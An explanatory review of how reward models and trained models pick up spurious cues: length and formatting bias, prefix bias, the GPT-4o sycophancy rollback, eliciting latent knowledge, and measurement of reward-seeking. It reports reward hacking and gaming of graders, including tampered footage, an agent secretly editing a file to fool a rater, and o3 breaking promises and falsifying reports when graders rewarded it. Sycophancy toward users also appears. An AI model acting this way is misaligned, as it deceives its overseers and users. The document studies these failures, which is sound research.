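The annotation is more likely to be right whenever *p* is greater than *q*. With *q* = 0.85 and *p* = 0.95, the odds are more than three to one in its favour. After training with *p* = 0.5, the models got 81% to 87% of the mathematics questions right without an annotation, so the switch should come when *p* is in that range. Jia and Wu found it at a slightly higher value. As with the portable X-ray machine, the models seem to have used the cue roughly as much as the training data justified.

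In mathematics, accuracy without the annotation also fell to between 32% and 41% at *p* = 1, as if the models had stopped learning to solve the problems. The calculation does not explain this drop, and Jia and Wu give no cause because the mathematics runs also used a different format and different training settings.

Even a rare cue can have this effect. In one run, about 61 of 6,000 training examples had an annotation, and Gemma's accuracy with a misleading annotation was 48%, compared with 82% for a model trained without annotations. The two figures come from test sets of different sizes. Telling the models to ignore the annotation made almost no difference.

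But training may not have created the whole tendency. A Qwen3 model trained only on general instructions, with no annotated questions, followed a misleading annotation 59.7% of the time. Jia and Wu suggest that training on plain questions may suppress a tendency the models already have. Their annotations were synthetic, and they did not measure how often real training data contain such scores.

A model may not learn to respond to an irrelevant cue even when the cue is reliable. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to search the web for factual questions and run code for mathematical ones. They added an irrelevant tag to all the training questions of one kind. A tag on the factual questions later made the agent search the web up to 39 percentage points more often during mathematics problems. An equally reliable tag on the mathematics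 questions had little effect on its use of code. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics, so it may have had no successful habit for the second tag to become associated with.

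## Which traces of the rating process do reward models learn?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train chatbots on the scores of a reward model that has learned from raters, because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. Raters have habits, just as the workers who wrote the inference datasets did. The arithmetic of a reward model's training partly determines which of these habits it can learn.

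### Scores from comparisons

A reward model *r* takes a prompt *x* and a reply *a* and gives a single number, r(x, a). In the standard method, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe it, each training example has one prompt and two replies, of which a rater has chosen one. The model's probability that *a* beats *b* is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

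P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))).

Equal scores give *a* a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that *a* wins. Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))), which pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected one's down.

Only the difference between the scores enters these formulas. Suppose a rater who is tired at the end of a long shift scores both replies two points lower. The difference stays the same, so the reward model learns nothing from the rater's tiredness. The same is true of a difficult prompt, a strict rater or the hour of the day, as long as it shifts both scores equally. Similarly, recognising the scanner didn't help on the matched test sets for hip fractures.

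A reward model can learn a separate score for a cue only if the cue differs between the two replies being compared. Length, layout, tone and the model that wrote the reply can all differ.

This protection is incomplete, because a circumstance that both replies share can still change how much a difference between them counts. If some raters like bulleted lists and others dislike them, the rater's identity favours neither reply by itself, but it affects whether a list helps. A reward model that could predict the rater from the prompt could reward lists for some prompts and penalise them for others.

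Absolute ratings don't have the protection that comparisons do. If raters give each reply a mark out of ten and the model learns to predict that mark, a tired rater's lower marks are part of what it has to predict, so anything in the input that hints at that rater improves the prediction.

### What a preference for length is worth

If raters pick the longer of two equally good replies 65% of the time, the reward model has to give the longer reply a bonus of ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 to match this.

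A somewhat better reply might win 60% of the time against a rival of the same length, a log-odds advantage of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. If the better reply is shorter, and the effects of quality and length add, its log-odds fall to −0.21 and it wins only 45% of the time.

The reward model predicts the raters' choices correctly here, but its scores can turn a slight tendency into a rule. The raters would still choose the better reply in 45 of 100 comparisons, while a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring reply would never choose it. Training a chatbot on the scores has a similar effect, and a chatbot can usually make a reply longer more easily than it can make it better.

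### Length and layout

Reward models do pay for length in practice. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) took a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and scored 4,000 replies with it. The scores rose strongly with length. That alone proves little, because the longer replies may have been better. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, have stronger evidence. They replaced the reward model with a reward for length and nothing else, and this reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which picked up the length bias in the preference data. (If whoever judged the improvement also favoured long replies, some of the improvement was itself an effect of length.)

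Raters favour long and formatted replies in several datasets, though not equally. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly raters favoured various traits in three sources: MultiPref, which has ratings from experts and non-experts; LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots; and PRISM, a research dataset. A positive number means raters tended to choose the reply with more of the trait.

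| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

A rater may pick the longer reply because they want the detail, a preference the developer may want the model to satisfy. They may also pick it because reading both replies carefully takes time and length looks like effort, in which case the choice is an accident of the rating process.

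At least part of raters' preference for longer replies seems to be taste. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 replies. Length counted for less in the ratings of participants whose written comments asked for shorter answers, even if the comments came from an earlier conversation, and for more among those who wanted longer answers. If raters had used length only to save effort, we wouldn't expect their ratings to match their requests. But the study doesn't establish how much of the average preference for length is taste. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove the bias, also leaves open whether people's true preferences are independent of length.

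*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of other traits. Earlier studies chose in advance which traits to test. Movva and colleagues instead converted each reply's text into a list of numbers, took the difference between the two lists in each pair, and trained a small network to describe that difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model then put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

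On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. Predictions from a handful of describable features like these had an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. The features alone therefore gave about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where correctness probably matters more.

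Movva and colleagues caution that the features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. A reward model can learn any feature that predicts a choice, whether or not it causes the choice.

### The replies on offer

Raters can only express a preference about something if the replies differ on it, so the way developers produce the replies limits what a reward model can learn. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed their raters to start conversations about their values. PRISM drew its replies from 21 language models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment had one model write four replies with "diverse values", and these differ more in content. For example, one might recommend a luxury holiday and another a cheap one.

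The second method seems to have produced a misleading cue. Replies in Community Alignment that stressed sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The instruction to vary the values probably introduced it. The raters objected to irrelevant content, and the way the replies were chosen linked irrelevance to sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answer to a question about it. Movva and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not show it happening in a reward model.

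HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its raters marked down replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, lowering those replies' win rate by 14 points. The raters may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a reward model could learn that admitting uncertainty is always bad.

Other results seem to reflect raters' real preferences, which a developer may still not want to satisfy. The strongest effect on LMArena was against refusals, at −31 points. When the researchers examined the clearest cases, they found that refusing had usually been right, because the request was toxic and the other reply often contained unsafe content. Some visitors wanted that content, so these votes can be explained without a flaw in the rating process.

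Raters' tastes also conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on LMArena and in a dataset of Reddit comments but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often train one reward model on a mixture of such datasets. The model might average the tastes, or it might learn to infer from the prompt which group of raters compared the responses and apply that group's taste. The formula allows the second outcome because only terms that depend on the prompt alone cancel.

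### How much of a reply does the model need?

Researchers exposed annotators' habits in inference datasets by hiding the premise. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did something similar to preference data by cutting off the end of every reply. They trained reward models of about 2 billion parameters on the shortened replies and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

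| Part of each reply kept for training | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| First 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 70.6% |
| First 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| First 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 67.1% |

Removing half of the text did almost no harm in any of the four datasets, and for RLHFlow it helped. The pattern is not limited to machine-written text, because people wrote the replies in SHP (the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, taken from Reddit), shown in the last column, while language models wrote the others.

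But training on shorter text changed what the models learned, even where their average accuracy stayed the same. When they were trained on half of each Skywork reply, their accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 73%, while their accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 78%.

The experiment doesn't show that reward models judge replies by their opening lines. An opening is often good evidence about the rest of a reply, because a refusal or a misunderstood question usually shows in the first sentence. Cutting every reply to the same fraction of its length also preserves relative length, so the models could have learned to reward length just as well from the shortened data.

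More worryingly, accuracy on UltraFeedback's separate truthfulness ratings fell only from 85% to 83% when the data kept just the first 30% of each reply. False statements can appear anywhere in a reply, so a model that had mainly learned to check facts should have lost more accuracy when 70% of the text was removed.

### Opening phrases

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a comment's opening affects its score. They trained a reward model on the part of SHP that comes from a legal advice forum, where the comment with more upvotes counts as better. They then compared the model's scores for copies of the same comment that differed only in a short opening sentence.

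The copy that began "I am a woman." beat the copy that began "I am a man." in 90% of cases. They beat the copy with no added opening in 99% and 93% of cases, respectively. The results for race were similar. "I am black." beat "I am white." 79% of the time, and each beat the copy with no added opening more than 90% of the time. The model seems to have favoured personal statements in general, and some more than others.

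These percentages measure how often one copy scored higher, not by how much. Since the copies were otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus would win nearly every time. A second test gives a better idea of the bonus's size. When Kumar and colleagues added "I am a woman." to only the worse comment in each pair, the model's agreement with the upvotes fell by 18 points from its normal 79%. The bonus was therefore large enough to reverse many real differences in quality, or at least in popularity.

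Kumar and colleagues found the bias in reward models built from seven different language models and conclude that it comes from the preference data. That is plausible, but the bias may also come from associations that the seven language models share from the web text they were first trained on. The test also doesn't show what in the forum gave personal openings an advantage. Few real replies start this way, so the result is better evidence that reward models are sensitive to surface wording than that this particular phrase distorts chatbots.

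### Which model wrote the reply?

Each language model has a recognisable style. When the two replies in a comparison come from different models, authorship does not cancel out. If raters favour one model's replies for any reason, a reward model can therefore learn to reward that model's style.

A reward model is a modified language model, and it might favor text that resembles its own base model's output. *RewardBench 2* offers only indirect evidence of this. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train a copy of the same chatbot, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Reasonably good reward models from the chatbot's own family raised the score to about that of a comparable model, 60.3. Reward models with a different starting point often failed to help, even some with top scores on the paper's benchmark.

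A bias towards familiar text would explain this, but so would unfamiliarity alone. The results also dropped when a reward model came from the right family but was trained on a different set of prompts, and a bias towards its own style can't explain that. In another experiment, 113 reward models only had to pick the best of 16 replies, and their benchmark scores predicted the results well (a correlation of 0.87). One model had written all 16 replies, so any bonus for authorship would have cancelled out. This is consistent with a bias towards familiar text but doesn't establish it, because training a chatbot also produces new kinds of text, while picking from a fixed set does not. A direct test would give reward models from several families the same pairs of equally good replies, with one reply from each family.

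Language models also do much of the rating, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. If GPT-4 favours responses from related models, a reward model trained on its ratings would learn the same preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that Malik and colleagues cite, gives some reason to expect this.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, made a rough check on such labels by scoring the replies in five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, the model gave the chosen reply the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. HelpSteer, whose labels come from averaged scores by people, was in the same range, so GPT-4's choices were not conspicuously worse than people's. These results are weak evidence about favouritism, because the disagreements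 could be errors by either side, and two judges that favour the same model family would agree with each other. The case for favouritism in AI-labelled preference data therefore rests mostly on what is known about language models as judges, and much less on the datasets themselves.

### The rater, the clock and the screen

Knowing who the rater is helps predict their choice. Community Alignment records which rater made each comparison, and Movva and colleagues used these records to estimate how much raters' tastes vary. Raters disagreed most about lists, which the majority preferred, while an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting the weight of this one feature for each rater, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1 points.

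As in MultiNLI, the rater's identity favours no answer by itself but helps a model interpret its input. An ordinary reward model does not receive this identity. It could perhaps infer it where raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM and Community Alignment, but the gain from adding identity by hand doesn't show whether reward models do this.

Response times might be another trace, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Each comparison has a single response time, which can indicate how strongly the rater preferred the winning reply but not which reply won. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) tested this on MultiPref, which has ratings by 227 crowdworkers. It ranked each worker's comparisons by speed and trained the reward model to put a larger gap between the two replies' scores when the worker had chosen quickly. This did not help, but ranking the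 comparisons by how much the four raters of each pair agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 points.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times were uninformative because MultiPref workers also had to justify their choices, which takes time however strong the preference is. The result concerns whether response times are useful training data. Reward models do not normally see these times, so they are unlikely to use them as a shortcut.

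If the software places replies at random, a reward model doesn't learn a rater's habit of choosing one side of the screen, because it scores each reply without information about its position. The habit only adds noise, which shrinks the score gaps the model learns. Suppose a rater clicks on the left-hand reply without reading in 20% of comparisons. A reply that should win 60% of the time then wins 58%, and the model learns a gap of 0.32 between the two replies' scores instead of 0.41.

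It becomes a cue if position goes together with something in the text. Suppose the software always puts a new model's replies on the left. The new model then wins 60% of comparisons between equally good replies, and its style earns a bonus of 0.41. To detect this, a developer would have to show some pairs both ways round. The arithmetic shows how screen position could matter, but how much it has affected real preference datasets is an open question here. (Some reward models read both replies together, in which case the order in the input matters too. Kumar and colleagues dealt with this by scoring every pair in both orders.)

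### When every item gets its own score

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a model can go wrong when it learns absolute ratings of image quality. The researchers trained models that read both images and text to predict the average score, from 1 to 5, that people had given each picture, and rewarded predictions that came close enough. They added a cue to the text of the request, such as a statement that the picture came from a good-quality or a bad-quality source. For one model, the cue matched the picture's quality about 90% of the time. For a control model, they shuffled the same cues at random.

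The table gives the correlation between the first model's predictions and the human scores, for four kinds of cue.

| Cue in the request | Cue matches quality | Cue reversed | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| A good or bad source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 |
| A preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 |
| A neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |

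The control models' correlations stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 whatever the cue. With the source description in place, the first model looked better than its control, with a correlation of 0.88, but it had no useful correlation when the description was reversed. The same picture scored 1.36 points higher when the text called its source good. Even the repeated sentence, which has nothing to do with quality, became a strong cue.

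The model already followed the preliminary rating closely before any training, and its correlation was −0.315 when the researchers reversed that rating. Training with shuffled cues almost eliminated the effect, while training with informative cues strengthened the model's response to the same picture. The result depended on how reliable the cue was during training, as it did for the language models that learned to follow "(Reward: 5)".

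The researchers planted these cues, so the experiment does not measure how common such cues are in real ratings. In a comparison of two replies to the same prompt, the effect of a sentence in the prompt would have cancelled out because both replies shared it. Comparing two pictures would not have removed the cue's effect in this way if each picture had its own source description.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

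Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also collect absolute ratings, since the user judges one reply without seeing an alternative. OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update reached all users on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

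The company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. This is the developer's own account, and it includes no published experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the other possible causes.

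Preference data does not always favour agreeable replies either. In Community Alignment, optimistic replies that left out criticism had a win rate 12 points higher, but Reddit users favoured a critical stance. Politeness helped in MultiPref and PRISM and made almost no difference on LMArena.

Collecting comparisons instead of thumbs would not necessarily have prevented the problem. One reply can be more flattering than another, so flattery does not cancel. OpenAI's tests with a small number of users, which normally include side-by-side comparisons, also looked good. Those users apparently did like the new model, which makes this a case of taste more than of a faulty interface. The trouble is that what people enjoy in a single reply can differ from what serves them over many conversations. (It is a further question what a model learns when raters reward agreement because they are wrong about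 the facts.)

It also matters whose taste the model learns. OpenAI noted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead because the user tests were positive. It later called that decision wrong and said it would block future launches because of such impressions, even when user tests looked good.

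## When raters are wrong, does the model learn the truth or what they believe?

Suppose raters label a training set by answering 100 yes-or-no questions, and they all get the same 20 wrong. A model that always gives the true answer matches 80 of the labels, while one that gives the answer the raters believe matches all 100. Because training pushes a model to match the labels, it favours the model that follows the raters' beliefs. A test on new questions labelled by the same raters would favour that model too.

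This depends on the raters sharing the mistake. If each rater instead made random errors on 20% of the questions, a model couldn't predict from a question whether its label was wrong. A model that had learned the truth would match about 80 in 100 new labels, and no model could expect to do better. Adding raters would also help, because a majority of three would be wrong on about 10% of the questions and a majority of five on about 6%. When the raters share a mistake, the majority is wrong on the same 20 questions however many people vote.

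Correcting labels helps slowly. If experts recheck ten of the 100 questions at random, they will find about two of the 20 mistakes. Once they correct those two, the model that gives true answers matches 82 labels, and the model that gives the raters' answers matches 98. The two match the same number of labels only once experts have corrected ten mistakes. Leaving out the 20 questions the raters got wrong doesn't favour the truth either, because both models match all of the remaining 80 labels.

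Raters can also disagree with a developer without being wrong. One way to tell a mistaken belief from a taste is to ask whether the rater would change the verdict after learning the facts. A rater who approved a program because it seemed to work would change that verdict after seeing it crash, while one who likes bulleted lists would still like them.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known analysis of mistaken raters. It starts from a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and is usually explained using the example of a vault.

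An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a proposed series of actions, such as locking a door, and predicts the camera footage that would follow. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to the owners. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let it disappear and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows a diamond. To predict footage accurately, the predictor probably has to keep track of the tampering, so its internal state contains information that the owners want but can't see.

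The owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People provide the training labels by watching footage and answering the same questions. Two very different reporters could fit those labels. A direct translator finds the information about the diamond in the predictor's state and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what the footage shows and gives the answer a person watching it would believe.

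| What happens | Footage | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

People judge the first two cases correctly, and the two reporters give identical answers in them. Both reporters therefore get the same training penalty, and no number of such examples can separate them. They give different answers in the third case, but its label is wrong and favours the human simulator. A correct label would favour the direct translator, but only someone who knew about the tampering could supply it, and the owners need the reporter for tampering that nobody can detect.

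### Proposed answers and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" tries to construct a case where it works poorly. They spend much of the report on ways to build richer datasets, and argue that none of them solves the problem.

Using better labellers, such as experts with more time and other AI systems to help them, would only partly solve the problem. The experts would detect more kinds of tampering and label those cases correctly, so a model that simulated the original, less careful labellers would no longer fit the labels. But a model that simulated the experts would still fit every label, and it would give wrong answers whenever the experts were fooled.

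Additional sensors can also be fooled. The owners could put a scale under the diamond and keep its readings from the labellers. If the reporter answers "yes" when the scale reads zero, that suggests it is reporting what the labellers would believe. This check can catch tampering that affects only the camera. However, a system that searches for actions with good-looking predicted results may find some that fool the scale as well, and a developer who replies that the scale is impossible to fool is assuming that the hard case never arises.

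Another approach is to train the reporter with a preference for simplicity. This favors a direct translator over a human simulator if looking up an answer is simpler than modeling how people interpret footage. It may not be simpler when the predictor doesn't use human concepts. A very accurate predictor might keep track of atoms, or of patterns nobody has a word for, with nothing in its state that corresponds neatly to "the diamond". The translator would then need a long and complicated rule for when such a state counts as "the diamond is in the vault", and a model of a person looking at a screen could well be shorter. Christiano and colleagues call matching the predictor's concepts to human ones "ontology identification" and consider it a crucial part of the problem.

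Favouring reporters that answer quickly runs into the same counterexample, since a complicated translation can also be slow. Developers could also ask many related questions and penalise contradictions. That would catch a crude simulator, but a person fooled by the footage can hold false beliefs that are consistent with each other, and a simulation of that person can reproduce them.

The breaker needs only one conceivable case where a strategy fails to win a round of this game, so a losing strategy might still work in ordinary training. The counterexamples are reasons to doubt any guarantee, but they don't establish how often networks become human simulators. That would depend partly on how easily a network can learn each rule, as with other shortcuts.

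### What can a developer recover from mistaken ratings?

Human simulators are a problem because the developer takes the rater's verdict at face value. If the developer knew what the rater believed, a mistaken verdict could still be informative. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand to train it to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and approved. Taking their approval at face value rewards the hand for hovering, but a developer who knows what they believed can conclude that they value grasping and reward that instead.

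Earlier work by Lang and other colleagues (2024), which Lang and Forré build on, studied raters who see only part of what happened. It treated a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, and used theoretical toy examples to show that modelling such beliefs can help a system learn from feedback. Since people hardly form a probability for every possible sequence of events, Lang and Forré use features instead, which are high-level properties such as "the ball was grasped". The value of a behaviour ξ to the rater is

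G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) × R(ω),

where the sum runs over the features ω, λ(ξ, ω) is how strongly the feature is really present and R(ω) is how much the rater likes it. The rater cannot see λ. On receiving an observation *o*, such as a video, the rater forms a belief ε(o, ω) about how strongly each feature is present and gives the score

S(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) × R(ω).

Both formulas use the same likes and dislikes R, and only the beliefs can be wrong. Suppose the robot can also scratch the table, and the rater gives three videos these scores.

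| What the robot does | What the rater believes | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its hand in front of the ball | It grasped the ball | 10 | 0 |
| Grasps the ball and scratches the table in view | It did both | 7 | 7 |
| Grasps the ball and scratches the table out of view | It grasped the ball | 10 | 7 |

A system trained directly on the scores would learn that hovering is as good as grasping, and that a scratch is harmless when it happens off camera. A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can instead use the scores to solve for the values of a grasp and a scratch. The first video gives R(grasp) = 10, and the second gives 10 + R(scratch) = 7, so R(scratch) = −3. These two values produce the last column, including the correct value for the scratch that the rater never saw.

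The solution depends on the second video. If the camera never showed a scratch, R(scratch) would appear in none of the equations and could have any value. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains about the value of any possible behaviour. They prove that a belief model is complete if the raters' beliefs about all the observations, combined linearly, cover every combination of features that can occur. If grasping always scratched the table, for example, the developer would need only the sum of the two values.

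This modelling would still be necessary if the rater saw everything. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof, which a rater can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct.

The result requires the developer to know what the rater believes about each observation and which features the rater uses, although Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of a person's features. The developer must also know which features are really present in order to calculate that hovering is worth 0. In the vault example, the reporter was supposed to supply that information.

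Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by proving that an exact belief model is unnecessary. A complete model is enough if it "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every set of values and scores compatible with the true model. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, provided that a linear translation maps those representations to the rater's features and agrees with the rater's beliefs. This suggestion is preliminary, and they have not tested it experimentally.

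### How accurate must the model of the rater be?

A model of a person's beliefs will always contain some errors, and even small ones can matter. Suppose a rater has a faint impression, of strength 0.1, that the robot grasped the ball, and gives 1 point. The value of grasping is then 1 / 0.1 = 10. A developer who estimates the strength as 0.05 would calculate a value of 20.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how badly a wrong model of human behavior can mislead a learner about what people want. In their setting, people demonstrate a task instead of rating it, and the learner infers what they want from their actions, using an assumed model of how people act. The researchers measured the error in that model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one set of probabilities is from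 another.

Their first theorem shows that, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering, a slightly wrong model of human behaviour can lead to a badly wrong estimate of the reward. For any dataset and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible human whose behaviour stays within that limit of the assumed model in every situation, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error of the learner's estimate is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The dataset doesn't have to be an unlikely one, because each recorded action can be the one this human was most likely to take.

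The proof, however, uses a very peculiar human, who differs from the model only at the exact actions that happen to be in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and their second theorem rules it out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward rises, it cannot become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla would not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under this assumption,

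average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence,

where *c* measures how sharply the probabilities of actions depend on the reward. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including a test with a bias derived from real people's play, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward.

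This is fairly reassuring about ordinary biases such as short-sightedness, but less so about rare deceptions. The second theorem averages error over the situations the person actually encounters, so if tampering is rare, a model of the person that is wrong only about tampering has a small average error. The bound also applies to the estimated reward, not to what a system does with it. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small disagreement about the reward leads to much worse behaviour, and a system that searches for actions its raters would approve may seek out just those disagreements.

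### Experiments with raters who were wrong

The robot hand example shows that mistaken raters can teach a system the wrong behaviour. The raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball and wrongly believed it had, so the error was in their beliefs, not their preferences. Lang and Forré also describe experiments in which software played the rater, so that researchers could control what information it had. In one, the rater could see that an agent had reached a goal but not whether it was a good goal (a diamond) or a bad one (a ghost). The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model convinced the rater that a checklist was complete by editing a file without the rater's knowledge.

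For language models, early evidence came from work on sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes preferred a convincing reply that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one. Belief and taste are hard to separate here, because a rater who chose the agreeable reply may have believed it, or may have known better and still found it more pleasant. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 later brought flattery to a product with hundreds of millions of users, but much of it was praise and encouragement, which often can't be factually right or wrong.

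A 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence about beliefs, because its tasks had right answers. As Lang and Forré summarise it, people with limited time or skill to check language models' answers or computer programs were misled into thinking that the models performed better than they did. Those people would presumably have withdrawn their approval on learning that an answer was wrong. But a model can learn to be convincing without representing what a rater believes. The experiment shows that training on mistaken approval can make errors harder to spot, but not that the model had become a human simulator.

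### Do models track what their grader wants?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The researchers compare a reward-seeking model to the pneumonia network that recognised the hospital. Like the two reporters, a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

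To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward one way of writing a loop in a program, while users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then wrote programs. A summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap for a style *f* as

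rate of *f* when the grader likes *f* and the user doesn't − rate of *f* when the user likes *f* and the grader doesn't.

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the user's has a negative gap. The grader and the user have opposite preferences so that the gap shows which one the model follows. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model might have adopted the style because it inferred that users would like it too, or merely because the documents mentioned it so often. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

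Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over three coding styles and 14 tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

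In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not complete the task without it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
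| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did with the documents describing a grader that rewards completion. Perhaps training had already taught it to expect that kind of grader. The early version broke its promise less often with either set of documents than without them, and the researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made it more honest in general. Comparing the two sets is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone. A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

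The researchers also checked that the gap measures what they intended. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please. Another version of gpt-oss-120b, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Reading a model's written reasoning would have missed some cases. In tests designed to bring the behaviour out, two versions of o3 mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but chose the action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

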